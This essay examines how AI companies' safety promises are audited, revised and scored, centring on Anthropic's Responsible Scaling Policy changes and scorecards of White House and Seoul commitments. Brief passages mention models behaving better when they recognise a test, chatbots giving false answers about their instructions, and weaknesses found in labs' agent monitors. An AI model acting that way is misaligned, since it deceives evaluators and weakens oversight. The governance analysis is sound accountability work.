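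Companies' whistleblower policies only partly fill this gap. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to agree in writing never to criticise it, threatening them with the loss of equity they had already earned. The company dropped the terms and later that year published its policy on raising concerns. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared seven companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. In its October 2024 safety framework, Anthropic promised to give staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the framework, and promised not to use non-disparagement terms that would stop people from raising safety concerns publicly.

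An employee's legal protection may also depend on whom they tell. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, to federal authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act. This list doesn't include outside evaluators, so a researcher who takes a concern to METR may have less legal protection than one who takes it to the government.

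### The auditors' own problems

Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluations, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's own criteria for independence rule out evaluators who depend on the company financially or operationally, and Accenture does not appear to clearly meet them. Anthropic concedes that the money should come from a pooled or government fund, but neither exists yet. If companies paid a levy into such a fund and the fund chose the evaluators, no company could reward a lenient evaluator with more work.

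Goodfire's role at OpenAI is closer to a contractor's. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers to use in improving safety, although Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests good motives, but an evaluator has a conflict of interest as soon as the company it evaluates seems likely to offer to buy it.

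Few organisations can do this work. Anthropic's *Charting a path to AI accountability* (2023) called for auditors with deep experience of machine learning and good security, and noted that people skilled at attacking models worked almost exclusively inside private labs. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*, but it lists fewer than thirty technical staff. In two months of that autumn, it published work on the internal systems of both Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator with so few companies to examine can't easily risk offending one of them. If METR makes a mistake in its methods, it may also repeat the mistake at every company it examines.

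### Published specifications and the models in use

Some companies publish a specification, which sets out how a model should behave, or a system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before the user's first message. The model people use may not match either document. Training may fail to produce the behaviour that the specification describes, and the published system prompt may be incomplete or out of date. Developers who access a model directly may also get different behaviour from people using the company's app, because the app adds its own instructions.

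In May 2025 xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its chatbot Grok's system prompt for unprompted replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. The company then began publishing Grok's prompts. Readers can examine the published text, but they have to trust xAI that the live service is using it. Asking the chatbot for its instructions is a poor test, since it may refuse or give a false answer.

Outsiders can test behaviour more reliably. Petri is a testing tool that Anthropic built and gave to the nonprofit Meridian Labs in May 2026. It uses one AI model to put another through scripted scenarios and a third to score the results for faults such as deception. An add-on lets testers use real system prompts from products, according to Clauday's *Anthropic Hands Petri to Meridian Labs*. But testers need the company to supply the right prompt, and a model may behave better when it recognises a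 test.

Rare faults also take a lot of testing to find. Suppose a model breaks a published rule once in every 1,000 conversations. A tester who runs 300 conversations has only a 26% chance of seeing it happen, and needs about 3,000 for a 95% chance. A service with a million conversations a day would break the rule about 1,000 times daily. The company can find such faults much sooner by monitoring its own service, which is a good reason to let evaluators see its logs.

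An embedded evaluator could check whether the company is running the prompt it published. The company would publish a hash of the prompt, a short string that changes if anyone alters the text. The evaluator would compute the hash of the live prompt at random times and report any mismatch. The same method would show whether customers are using the model that outsiders tested, without revealing its weights. Neither check would show whether the model obeys its specification, so the behavioural tests would still be necessary.

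### What a company can disclose safely

Each outsider with access is another target for thieves. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes neither group obtained anything sensitive but treated both incidents as near misses. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by codename (METR, 2026). Anthropic gives evaluators company computers and desks, which lowers the risk further because the most sensitive files never have to leave the building.

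The information that best shows whether a company keeps its promises is often harmless to publish. A rival learns little from the date of a promised test, the name of the person who approved a release, or an auditor's finding that the share of chip-hours was "above 15%". It would learn much more from the total number of chips or the training methods. A company can therefore publish the share and let only the auditor see the totals.

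METR also found new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. Before repairing such weaknesses, a company could disclose how many there are and how serious they are, and set a deadline for the repairs. It could publish the details once the repairs are done. If it missed the deadline, the evaluator could report that without explaining how to get past the monitor.

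## Changing a promise that others relied on

An auditor checks whether a company kept its promises as they were worded at the time, so a company can pass every audit by rewriting promises before they fall due. A change may be justified if the old promise was a mistake, but the company still owes something to the people who relied on it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented example, because the company has kept every version online since 2023 and its staff and critics have argued about the changes in public.

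### The original promise and its exceptions

Anthropic (2023) called the first version a "public commitment to a concrete framework" that would "evolve over time". It covered catastrophes that would not have happened without an AI model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and described the first few in detail. In bold type on the second page, it committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could put in place the safeguards for their level.

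METR had already proposed an escape clause for such policies in 2023. It would let a company carry on if the company thought other developers were creating unacceptable risks and it had exhausted every other way to prevent them. But the company would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

Anthropic's first exception was narrow. According to Williams and Freund, a footnote allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". This could apply if "a clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe, and AI could help stop it. An ordinary competitor with weak safeguards would hardly have qualified.

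Version 2, which took effect in October 2024, widened the exception to cover ordinary competitors. Under clause 7.1.7, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The wider exception is not among the eleven notable changes Anthropic lists in its log for version 2.

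In the same log, Anthropic describes version 2 as more flexible "while maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. It lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, and replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement to argue that its models were well short of each threshold. It also admitted small breaches of version 1, such as finishing one round of tests three days late.

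Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March, version 2.1 dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time Anthropic reached the level below. The company recorded this in the log, but the summary on its website mentions only the vaguer replacement. In May, version 2.2 stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued reasonably that terrorists were more likely to trick a model into helping them than to have an employee steal it, but it narrowed the standard just before putting ASL-3 into force that month.

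### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. For each dangerous capability, Anthropic now sets out both what it plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. If AI could automate the work of a top research team, for example, Anthropic thinks developers should be able to argue convincingly that even the most powerful states couldn't misuse or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research projects, central logs of all critical development work, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, and published reports.

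Williams and Freund point out that under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals had weaker ones. Under the new policy, it begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if its rivals do, or if it has a clear lead.

An appendix on competitors covers three situations:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a model that can automate AI research, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
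- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.
- If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic decides which situation applies and concedes that it will often lack the information to tell. The appendix doesn't require Anthropic to delay anything if several companies are close together and some are careless, which is roughly how Anthropic describes the current situation.

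The new policy also requires two kinds of document. The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety goals, which Anthropic may change and promises to grade itself on. Risk Reports come out every three to six months and assess the danger from the company's models, including some used only internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August sets out its argument about misalignment as numbered claims, one of which is that a severe hidden fault affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Readers can therefore see which claim they would have to reject to reach a different conclusion.

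The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each Risk Report. If they justify going ahead largely because rivals would create the danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too, and Anthropic must describe what it did to warn the public and seek regulation. This provision is the closest remaining equivalent of the old escape clause. External review is required only if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and Anthropic has redacted so much that outsiders couldn't judge the report's conclusions.

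Anthropic revised the policy four more times in the next five months:

| Version | Date in 2026 | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarified that the threshold for automated research means a doubling in the pace of AI progress, which differs from a doubling in researchers' productivity. Stated that it may pause even where the policy doesn't require it. |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers, and promised it regular briefings. |
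| 3.3 | 26 May | Redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and refined the rules on when to report on a single model between Risk Reports. |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Ruled out counting the research threshold as met when overall progress is steady or slowing. Guaranteed fully unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, where previously all staff with regular clearance received them. Required itself to disclose each redaction. |

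Version 3.4 was still the latest when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

The repeated changes to the research threshold show how hard it is to draw such a line. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The threshold also requires that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the speed-up and that the trend seem likely to accelerate further. Two informed people could easily disagree about whether the threshold has been met.

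### Karnofsky's case for the change

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and spent about a year pushing for the rewrite. He says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he is enthusiastic about the rewrite and does not see it as a sad necessity.

Karnofsky argues that the old policy was useful when its safety goals were ambitious but achievable, because such goals get people working. One was blocking help with biological weapons, and many departments cooperated on it. The next level was generally understood to require protection against state-backed hackers. Staff found that goal "daunting and abstract". They could either try projects that were unlikely to succeed or improve security bit by bit and hope for more time. Karnofsky compares this to running five kilometres, where he gets a faster time by trying to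 beat his personal record than by trying to beat the world record.

Karnofsky says he felt pressure under the old policy to judge that models fell short of the higher thresholds, because a model crossing one would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down alone. He thought this could do the company extreme damage for little public benefit.

On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not yet meet one of the old thresholds, the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0 then removed the threshold. The removal fits Karnofsky's account, but it would also fit a company dropping a threshold it was about to cross. In Anthropic's favour, it had already published a report on the model's sabotage risk, similar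 to what crossing the threshold would have required.

Karnofsky also notes that the designers of the first policies imagined that a company would discover its model was dangerous and use the discovery to persuade governments to act. In May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer argue convincingly that its models posed little biological risk. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic adds that more powerful models are available before such trials finish. A company could spend years unable to show either that its model is safe or that it is dangerous.

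He concludes that a company that paused alone in the grey zone would seem to be raising a false alarm and would do little for safety. He accepts that pausing alone to warn others might one day be the best option, but he doesn't want Anthropic to be committed to it in advance.

Some of these points don't require dropping the pause. If expensive consequences distort the company's judgement, it could let an outsider decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. If some goals are out of reach, it could set nearer ones. The grey zone is arguably the situation the pause was designed for, since version 2 required Anthropic to show that its models were well short of the thresholds, even without proof of danger. Karnofsky's case against the pause therefore depends mostly on his prediction that a pause by one company alone would achieve nothing. He has the least direct evidence for this prediction,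 because no leading company had tried a long pause.

Karnofsky accepts that it was easy to think Anthropic had committed to pausing, and writes that "Anthropic is responsible for that". He says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had known people would treat any loosening as dishonourable. But he objects to a culture in which companies are afraid to admit mistakes, and wants people to judge each change on its merits.

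### What employees told people

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, is the commenter who recalled employees comparing the policy to a mast Anthropic had tied itself to. He says they also told him that the company was aiming to withstand state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it couldn't. If he remembers correctly, they were describing the requirement that Karnofsky later called implausible.

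Some of the public evidence comes from a 2023 exchange online, in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear", pointed to the bold text on the second page, and called such criticism "exceedingly lazy". After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger explained that he had meant only that the policy stated its conditions clearly, not that they would never change. Read literally, his comments support this. But the critic wanted to know whether the policy would make Anthropic stop, and a reader of the exchange would have concluded that it would.

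Habryka doesn't think Anthropic should have kept the promise. He thinks that the old policy was unworkable, that the company should never have published it, and that pausing just to comply with it would have looked like self-sabotage. But he argues that people should hold a company to account even for a promise it was right to break, because otherwise nobody could rely on the next one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also concludes that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to act on the old text.

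Some critics thought Anthropic had done this before. Ruben Bloom recalls Anthropic employees saying in 2022 that people could worry less about the company because it was committed to not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic later built some of the most capable models in the world, and by Bloom's account its employees then cited the scaling policy as the reason not to worry. The evidence for the earlier assurance is mostly private. Robert Long thinks Anthropic benefited from the impression that it had made this commitment, but says its official position never strictly implied it. The assurance Bloom remembers is hard to reconcile with what Amodei wrote in November 2026, that a company can pull others towards good practice more strongly if it leads, although leading also speeds up the field.

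### Whether a right to revise is an answer

Anthropic always reserved the right to change the policy, which is a good answer to complaints that a threshold moved or that tests became less frequent. A framework that "will evolve over time" could obviously change in those ways.

That answer is weaker for the pause, because Anthropic's revisions gave anyone who had read them good reason to expect that the methods would change but the commitment to pause would stay. In 2024 the company said it was keeping that commitment while making the rest of the policy more flexible. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still opened by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

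The answer is even weaker for people who asked an employee. Suppose an engineer in 2024 is choosing between two job offers and has noticed the footnote. She asks a senior researcher at Anthropic whether the company would really pause, and the researcher says yes, that is the point of the policy. If she complains two years later, the company can't answer her by pointing to the footnote, because she raised that doubt and got a specific reply. The company also benefited from that reply if she took the job.

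An employee can't bind a company by chatting at a party, and an experienced listener should know that. After a disappointment, people also remember assurances as firmer than they were. But these excuses are less convincing when many employees said similar things over several years, some of them in public, and the company did not correct them. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote that many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement and included himself among those at fault. He also said that no version of the policy had defined "commitment".

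A company could avoid the problem by giving its staff a short public note on which promises it might withdraw and how, and by correcting any employee who makes stronger promises. Anthropic would have found this awkward in 2023 because an honest note would have made the policy less attractive to recruits, who needed the note for the same reason.

### Three ways out of the old policy

Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options in early 2026. It could have kept the commitment and paused when the safeguards weren't ready, which Anthropic believed would have meant falling behind and losing its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the commitment and invoked the escape clause when the time came. Or it could have dropped the commitment, explained why, and offered a replacement.

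They prefer the third option because they think being honest about constraints is better than keeping a commitment that the company won't follow. The second option would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that it was adding little to the existing risk even when it was adding a lot. Karnofsky also objects that waiting would have left staff with two incompatible plans and shown rivals that a company can scrap such a promise as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

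Their first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative, and they still have several worries. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because admitting such risks in a Risk Report will cause less of an outcry than breaking a promise to pause. They also worry that other companies may copy the weaker commitments without the new reports, and that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own work. They are less troubled than some critics partly because they had never thought a pause likely, a reason that won't reassure people who had.

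The new policy also keeps part of the problem with the escape clause. Anthropic can still justify going ahead by comparing itself with its rivals, so it has a reason to play down how much it adds to the risk. Requiring the board and the trust to approve such an argument helps only if they are prepared to reject it.

Williams and Freund also argue that Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on its rivals, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or a board vote before it releases very capable models. Anthropic could also have promised a short pause after crossing a threshold, such as a fixed eight weeks, while outsiders examined the model. Karnofsky objects to stopping for as long as it takes, potentially for years. A short pause would have set Anthropic back far less, and Anthropic could have kept the promise whatever its rivals did.

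### The threshold arrives

Two statements by Anthropic in November 2026 gave some indication of how the new policy works under pressure. On 9 November, it published its judgement that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold for automated research, though Anthropic was uncertain. The next day, it disclosed in an amendment to its stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this disclosure on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The two statements are consistent because the policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

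This supports Karnofsky's claim that a company will find it easier to admit what its models can do if the admission doesn't force it to stop. Williams and Freund trace the threshold back to one of two in the old policy that, as Karnofsky reads it, would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down alone. Anthropic has since reworded the threshold, so the match isn't exact. But companies have strong reasons to be candid with investors in such a filing, which may explain the disclosure just as well as the new policy does.

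But a critic can draw the opposite lesson from the same facts, because the situation in which Anthropic had promised to pause arose less than nine months after it withdrew the promise. Outsiders can't check the judgement, because METR was not allowed to publish Anthropic's forecasts for future models, and the filing doesn't specify which models the company means or when it expects them. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

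On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). It also put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). The company was voluntarily doing much of what it had promised in 2023. Its share price rose on the news (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026), which suggests that investors can tolerate at least a short delay.

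So dropping the promise did not mean that Anthropic would never stop, as Karnofsky had said and version 3.1 had stated explicitly. The delay also weakens the argument that it was too risky for Anthropic to promise any pause at all. But nobody outside the company could have counted on this delay beforehand, and Anthropic can end it whenever it likes. In the essay announcing the delay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. He did not say there what evidence would persuade him.

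### How to revise a promise honestly

When a company is about to weaken a promise, people first need early notice so that they can object or make other plans. Anthropic gave this only in part. It acted before any model had, in its judgement, crossed the higher thresholds, which is much better than changing the rules just before a release. But Thomas dates early internal discussion of something like version 3 to January 2025, and says that drafts were widely visible to staff for at least three months before publication. The public got the new policy on the day it took effect. Between those early discussions and publication, Anthropic reissued the old commitment in version 2.2 without hinting that it was under review. Anthropic couldn't have announced the change in May 2025, because one employee's campaign is not a company decision, but it could have published a draft the following winter.

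The company should also publish the old and new wording side by side. Anthropic has done this for small changes. By May 2026 its website had marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but none for version 3.0, where readers most needed one. The change log covers that version in two sentences, one of which is a link. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, so a marked-up copy would have been nearly unreadable, but a table showing what had happened to each of the main commitments would have fitted on two pages. Williams and Freund did much of this work themselves. Anthropic fails this step, although it deserves some credit for keeping the old versions available.

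Anthropic did best at giving reasons. In its announcement, it listed what the old policy had achieved and where it had failed, and admitted that the policy's thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Karnofsky answered objections at length under his own name. The explanations differ in emphasis. In the new policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, meaning that no company can make AI safe alone. Karnofsky puts design flaws first and says that the poor prospects for regulation had been known for some time. If he is right, Anthropic could have told people sooner.

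Next, the company should identify who relied on the old promise and tell them directly what has changed for them. Anthropic did worst at this step. Its announcement discusses the policy's effect on its own teams, other companies and lawmakers, but not on the people who had joined, supported or defended Anthropic because of the pause. Karnofsky and Thomas both acknowledged the misleading impression, but Karnofsky wrote that his views were not Anthropic's, and Thomas was replying to critics online. An official statement could have admitted that employees had overstated the commitment. Anthropic could also have let staff who had joined because of the pause leave within a few months and keep their unvested shares. Few might have accepted, but the offer would have shown that the company took their reliance seriously.

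Finally, the company has to say what replaces the promise, and people have to be able to tell whether the replacement is working. Anthropic's early record here is good. By April 2026 it had launched the security research projects on its Roadmap, which was an easy goal. A harder one was to build an internal system that finds ways around its biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders who compete for its rewards. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic completed this in October, almost three months early. Anthropic judged the result itself, by comparing the system's results with those from contests it had run between April and September.

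Anthropic has also obtained more outside review than the policy required at the time. In October, METR researchers assessed the misalignment section of the August Risk Report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. They call the review relatively lightweight because they worked only from the company's own report. The veto is still a problem even though Anthropic didn't use it, because readers would never learn of a review that the company blocked.

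Habryka objects to calling any of this a commitment, because Anthropic has just shown that it can withdraw one, and would rather the company said "intending". Thomas thinks it is fair to say that Anthropic is committed to something under its current policy. The choice of word matters less if readers know how the company can change the policy. At present, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the trust, and Anthropic publishes the new text no later than the day it takes effect. It could therefore withdraw any of the new commitments without advance public notice. Anthropic could instead adopt a rule that no weakening takes effect until ninety days after publication, unless the trust approves an emergency exception. That would still let it correct its mistakes.

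## Scoring what companies did against what they promised

Companies revise their promises, so checking whether they kept them requires a dated record of what each company had promised at the time. Several groups have built such records. Their results depend heavily on how they treat a promise when nobody outside the company has evidence that it was kept or broken.

### How to build the record

The scorer first collects statements with their dates and saves copies, because companies take old pages off their websites. The scorer then sorts the statements by kind and keeps only the commitments for scoring.

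The scorer then writes down the test for each commitment before looking at what the company did. Suppose a company has promised a safety report with every major release. The scorer has to decide which releases are major, whether the report must appear on the day of release, and what it must contain. People who decide these points afterwards tend to favour companies they like. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI and its critics were still arguing about the test after the model was released.

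Only then does the scorer search for evidence, keep a list of where they looked, and give each promise one of four marks.

| Mark | When to use it | Promises in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Evidence shows that the company did what it promised | 4 |
| Broken | Evidence shows that it did not | 1 |
| Not yet due | The deadline or condition has not arrived | 2 |
| Undisclosed | The promise is due, but there is no evidence either way | 3 |

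The company in the example has made ten promises, and eight have fallen due. Outsiders can judge only five of those eight, because the company has not disclosed the results of the other three. It kept four of the five, or 80%. If it broke all three undisclosed promises, it kept 50% of the eight, and if it kept all three, it kept 87.5%. The scorer should publish this range next to the 80%, because the company chooses what to disclose and has less reason to disclose its failures.

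If a company promised to publish something and the deadline has passed, silence counts as a breach. If a company withdrew a promise before it fell due, as Anthropic did with its pause, the scorer should record the withdrawal and its date. Otherwise the promise disappears from the record and the company's score may improve.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on their models, study risks to society, and apply AI to society's greatest challenges.

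Four researchers from Brown, Harvard and Stanford scored all sixteen companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The commitments didn't specify how much a company had to do, so the researchers divided the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators: secure storage, a programme for detecting insider threats, and access only for staff who need it. The researchers wrote criteria for each indicator. To get the point for "empowering" its trust and safety team, a company had to identify the team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. The researchers refined the criteria as they scored, which isn't ideal, but using the commitments' own words limited how much the criteria could change.

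The researchers scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, for a total of 480 decisions. They used only what the companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. A company got 1 if its documents showed that it had met the indicator and 0 if they didn't. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed on 363 of them (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The researchers call this substantial agreement, but two people who each answered yes at random half the time would agree on about half the cases, so the scorers were only about halfway between chance and full agreement. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments.

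The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only months before the evidence cutoff. Every company got the point for reporting what its models can do, which also helps to advertise them, but none got the point for helping citizens to understand AI.

The researchers single out the protection of model weights, where the average score was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. These figures count Palantir, which apparently builds no frontier models, as a zero. The study's detailed tables instead give Palantir full marks by default, which raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero. Either result is poor, and the commitment matters a lot because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its maker's safeguards.

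Default marks raised scores more on the commitment to label AI-generated content, where the average was 92%. Many companies got full marks because they made no models that generate audio or images. Nvidia scored 50% overall, but four of its fifteen points were default marks. Without those four indicators, it would have scored 11 out of 26, or 42%. It would have been better to leave such promises out of the total, as the worked example does with promises that are not yet due.

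The study measures public disclosure. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so most of the zeros would count as "undisclosed" in the worked example, not "broken". The 53% average is therefore close to the bottom of the possible range. Forty of the zeros are for public reporting. If the companies had met all the other commitments without documenting it, the average would be about 92%. That is surely too high, because some companies did publish something that the researchers found inadequate. For example, they rejected Meta's claim to have shared information with other companies because Meta had only released it publicly.

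The study's scores can also be too generous. The researchers accepted companies' documents as accurate, and gave points for good steps even when other conduct worked against them. Meta got its point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, since a company may already have been doing the same things. The researchers suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did to fulfil it. They praise Anthropic for a web page that already matches its commitments to its actions.

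### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies mainly on how safe their practices are, whatever they have promised. Its July 2026 index, the fourth, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could escape human control), governance, and information sharing. The institute collected evidence until 3 June and sent every company a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

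Seven outside experts then graded the companies. They included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford. Each expert graded only the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the results for the six areas. The top grade, A+, is worth 4.3.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | 2024 Seoul promise to publish a framework |
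|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | Signed, published |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Signed, published |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Signed, published |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | Signed, published |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | Signed, not published |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | Not signed |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | Signed, published |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | Not signed |
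| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | Signed, not published |

No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, the weakest area. The experts also criticised the four companies that had weakened their promises to pause. The panel found that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, that Meta had backslid, and that OpenAI had left room to adjust its requirements to what competitors do. One expert wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel argued that a promise to pause must hold whatever competitors do, because conditional promises encourage a race to the bottom.

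Readers can easily confirm the retreats by comparing the old and new texts. Karnofsky and others disagree with the panel about whether a company should promise to pause alone, but that is a separate question of strategy. The panel still gave Anthropic's safety framework the highest grade, a B-, because it judged the current document the most detailed. That grade doesn't measure how far readers can trust Anthropic's next promise.

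The two scorecards put nearly the same companies at the top, but they measure different things. OpenAI's 83.3% in the White House study is based on whether public documents showed that it had done what it promised, while its C in the index is based on whether experts thought its practices were good enough. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, so it could not break them, but it still got an F for its safety framework because it has none.

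The White House study is easier to check, because the researchers published a reason and a source for each of the 480 scores. The institute published its evidence but keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the panel agreed or one harsh grader pulled an average down. However, the index's experts could consider lawsuits and investigative journalism, which the White House study excluded. The index also appears twice a year with mostly the same indicators, so readers can follow changes, such as xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh. But the institute has to assume that companies' official reports are true, and says it often can't distinguish a company that discloses little from one that does little.

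### The Seoul commitments and late reports

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to set out the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't keep below those thresholds. The thresholds were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025. This commitment is easier to score than most of the White House ones because it required a document by a set date.

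The Midas Project (2025) checked the results when the deadline passed on 10 February 2025. It found ten of the sixteen companies had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six got an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete even in the better frameworks.

Four more companies signed later. According to METR, by December 2025 twelve of the twenty had published a framework, six had published nothing, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had a framework covering AI that runs on its devices. METR's count looks better than the Midas Project's, partly because companies had had ten more months and partly because METR counts documents without judging them. METR's twelve include Meta and xAI, which the Midas Project had marked as falling short.

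xAI had published only an eight-page draft by the February deadline. It promised a finished version by 10 May 2025 and missed that date too, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported from the Midas Project's findings. The company gave no official explanation, according to AIChief's *Elon Musk’s xAI Fails to Deliver Promised AI Safety Report*. The finished framework came out that August. A scorer should mark the May promise as broken and note that xAI delivered about three months late, since a late framework is much better than none.

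Google's case is harder to score. In late March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) pointed out that Google had promised the White House such reports for major releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly met that threshold, since Google advertised that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". But the commitment set no deadline, and Google published a model card later. A scorer who set no deadline beforehand would therefore mark the promise as kept, even though it would count as broken if reports were due on the day of release.

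That August a group of British lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust", according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). They complained that the model card was minimal and gave no real detail about outside testing, and that Google would not confirm whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had taken part. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments, including the Seoul ones. It told TIME that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. It also confirmed to the magazine that the institute had no access to the model before the release, so any testing by the institute could still find faults but couldn't help Google decide whether to release the model.

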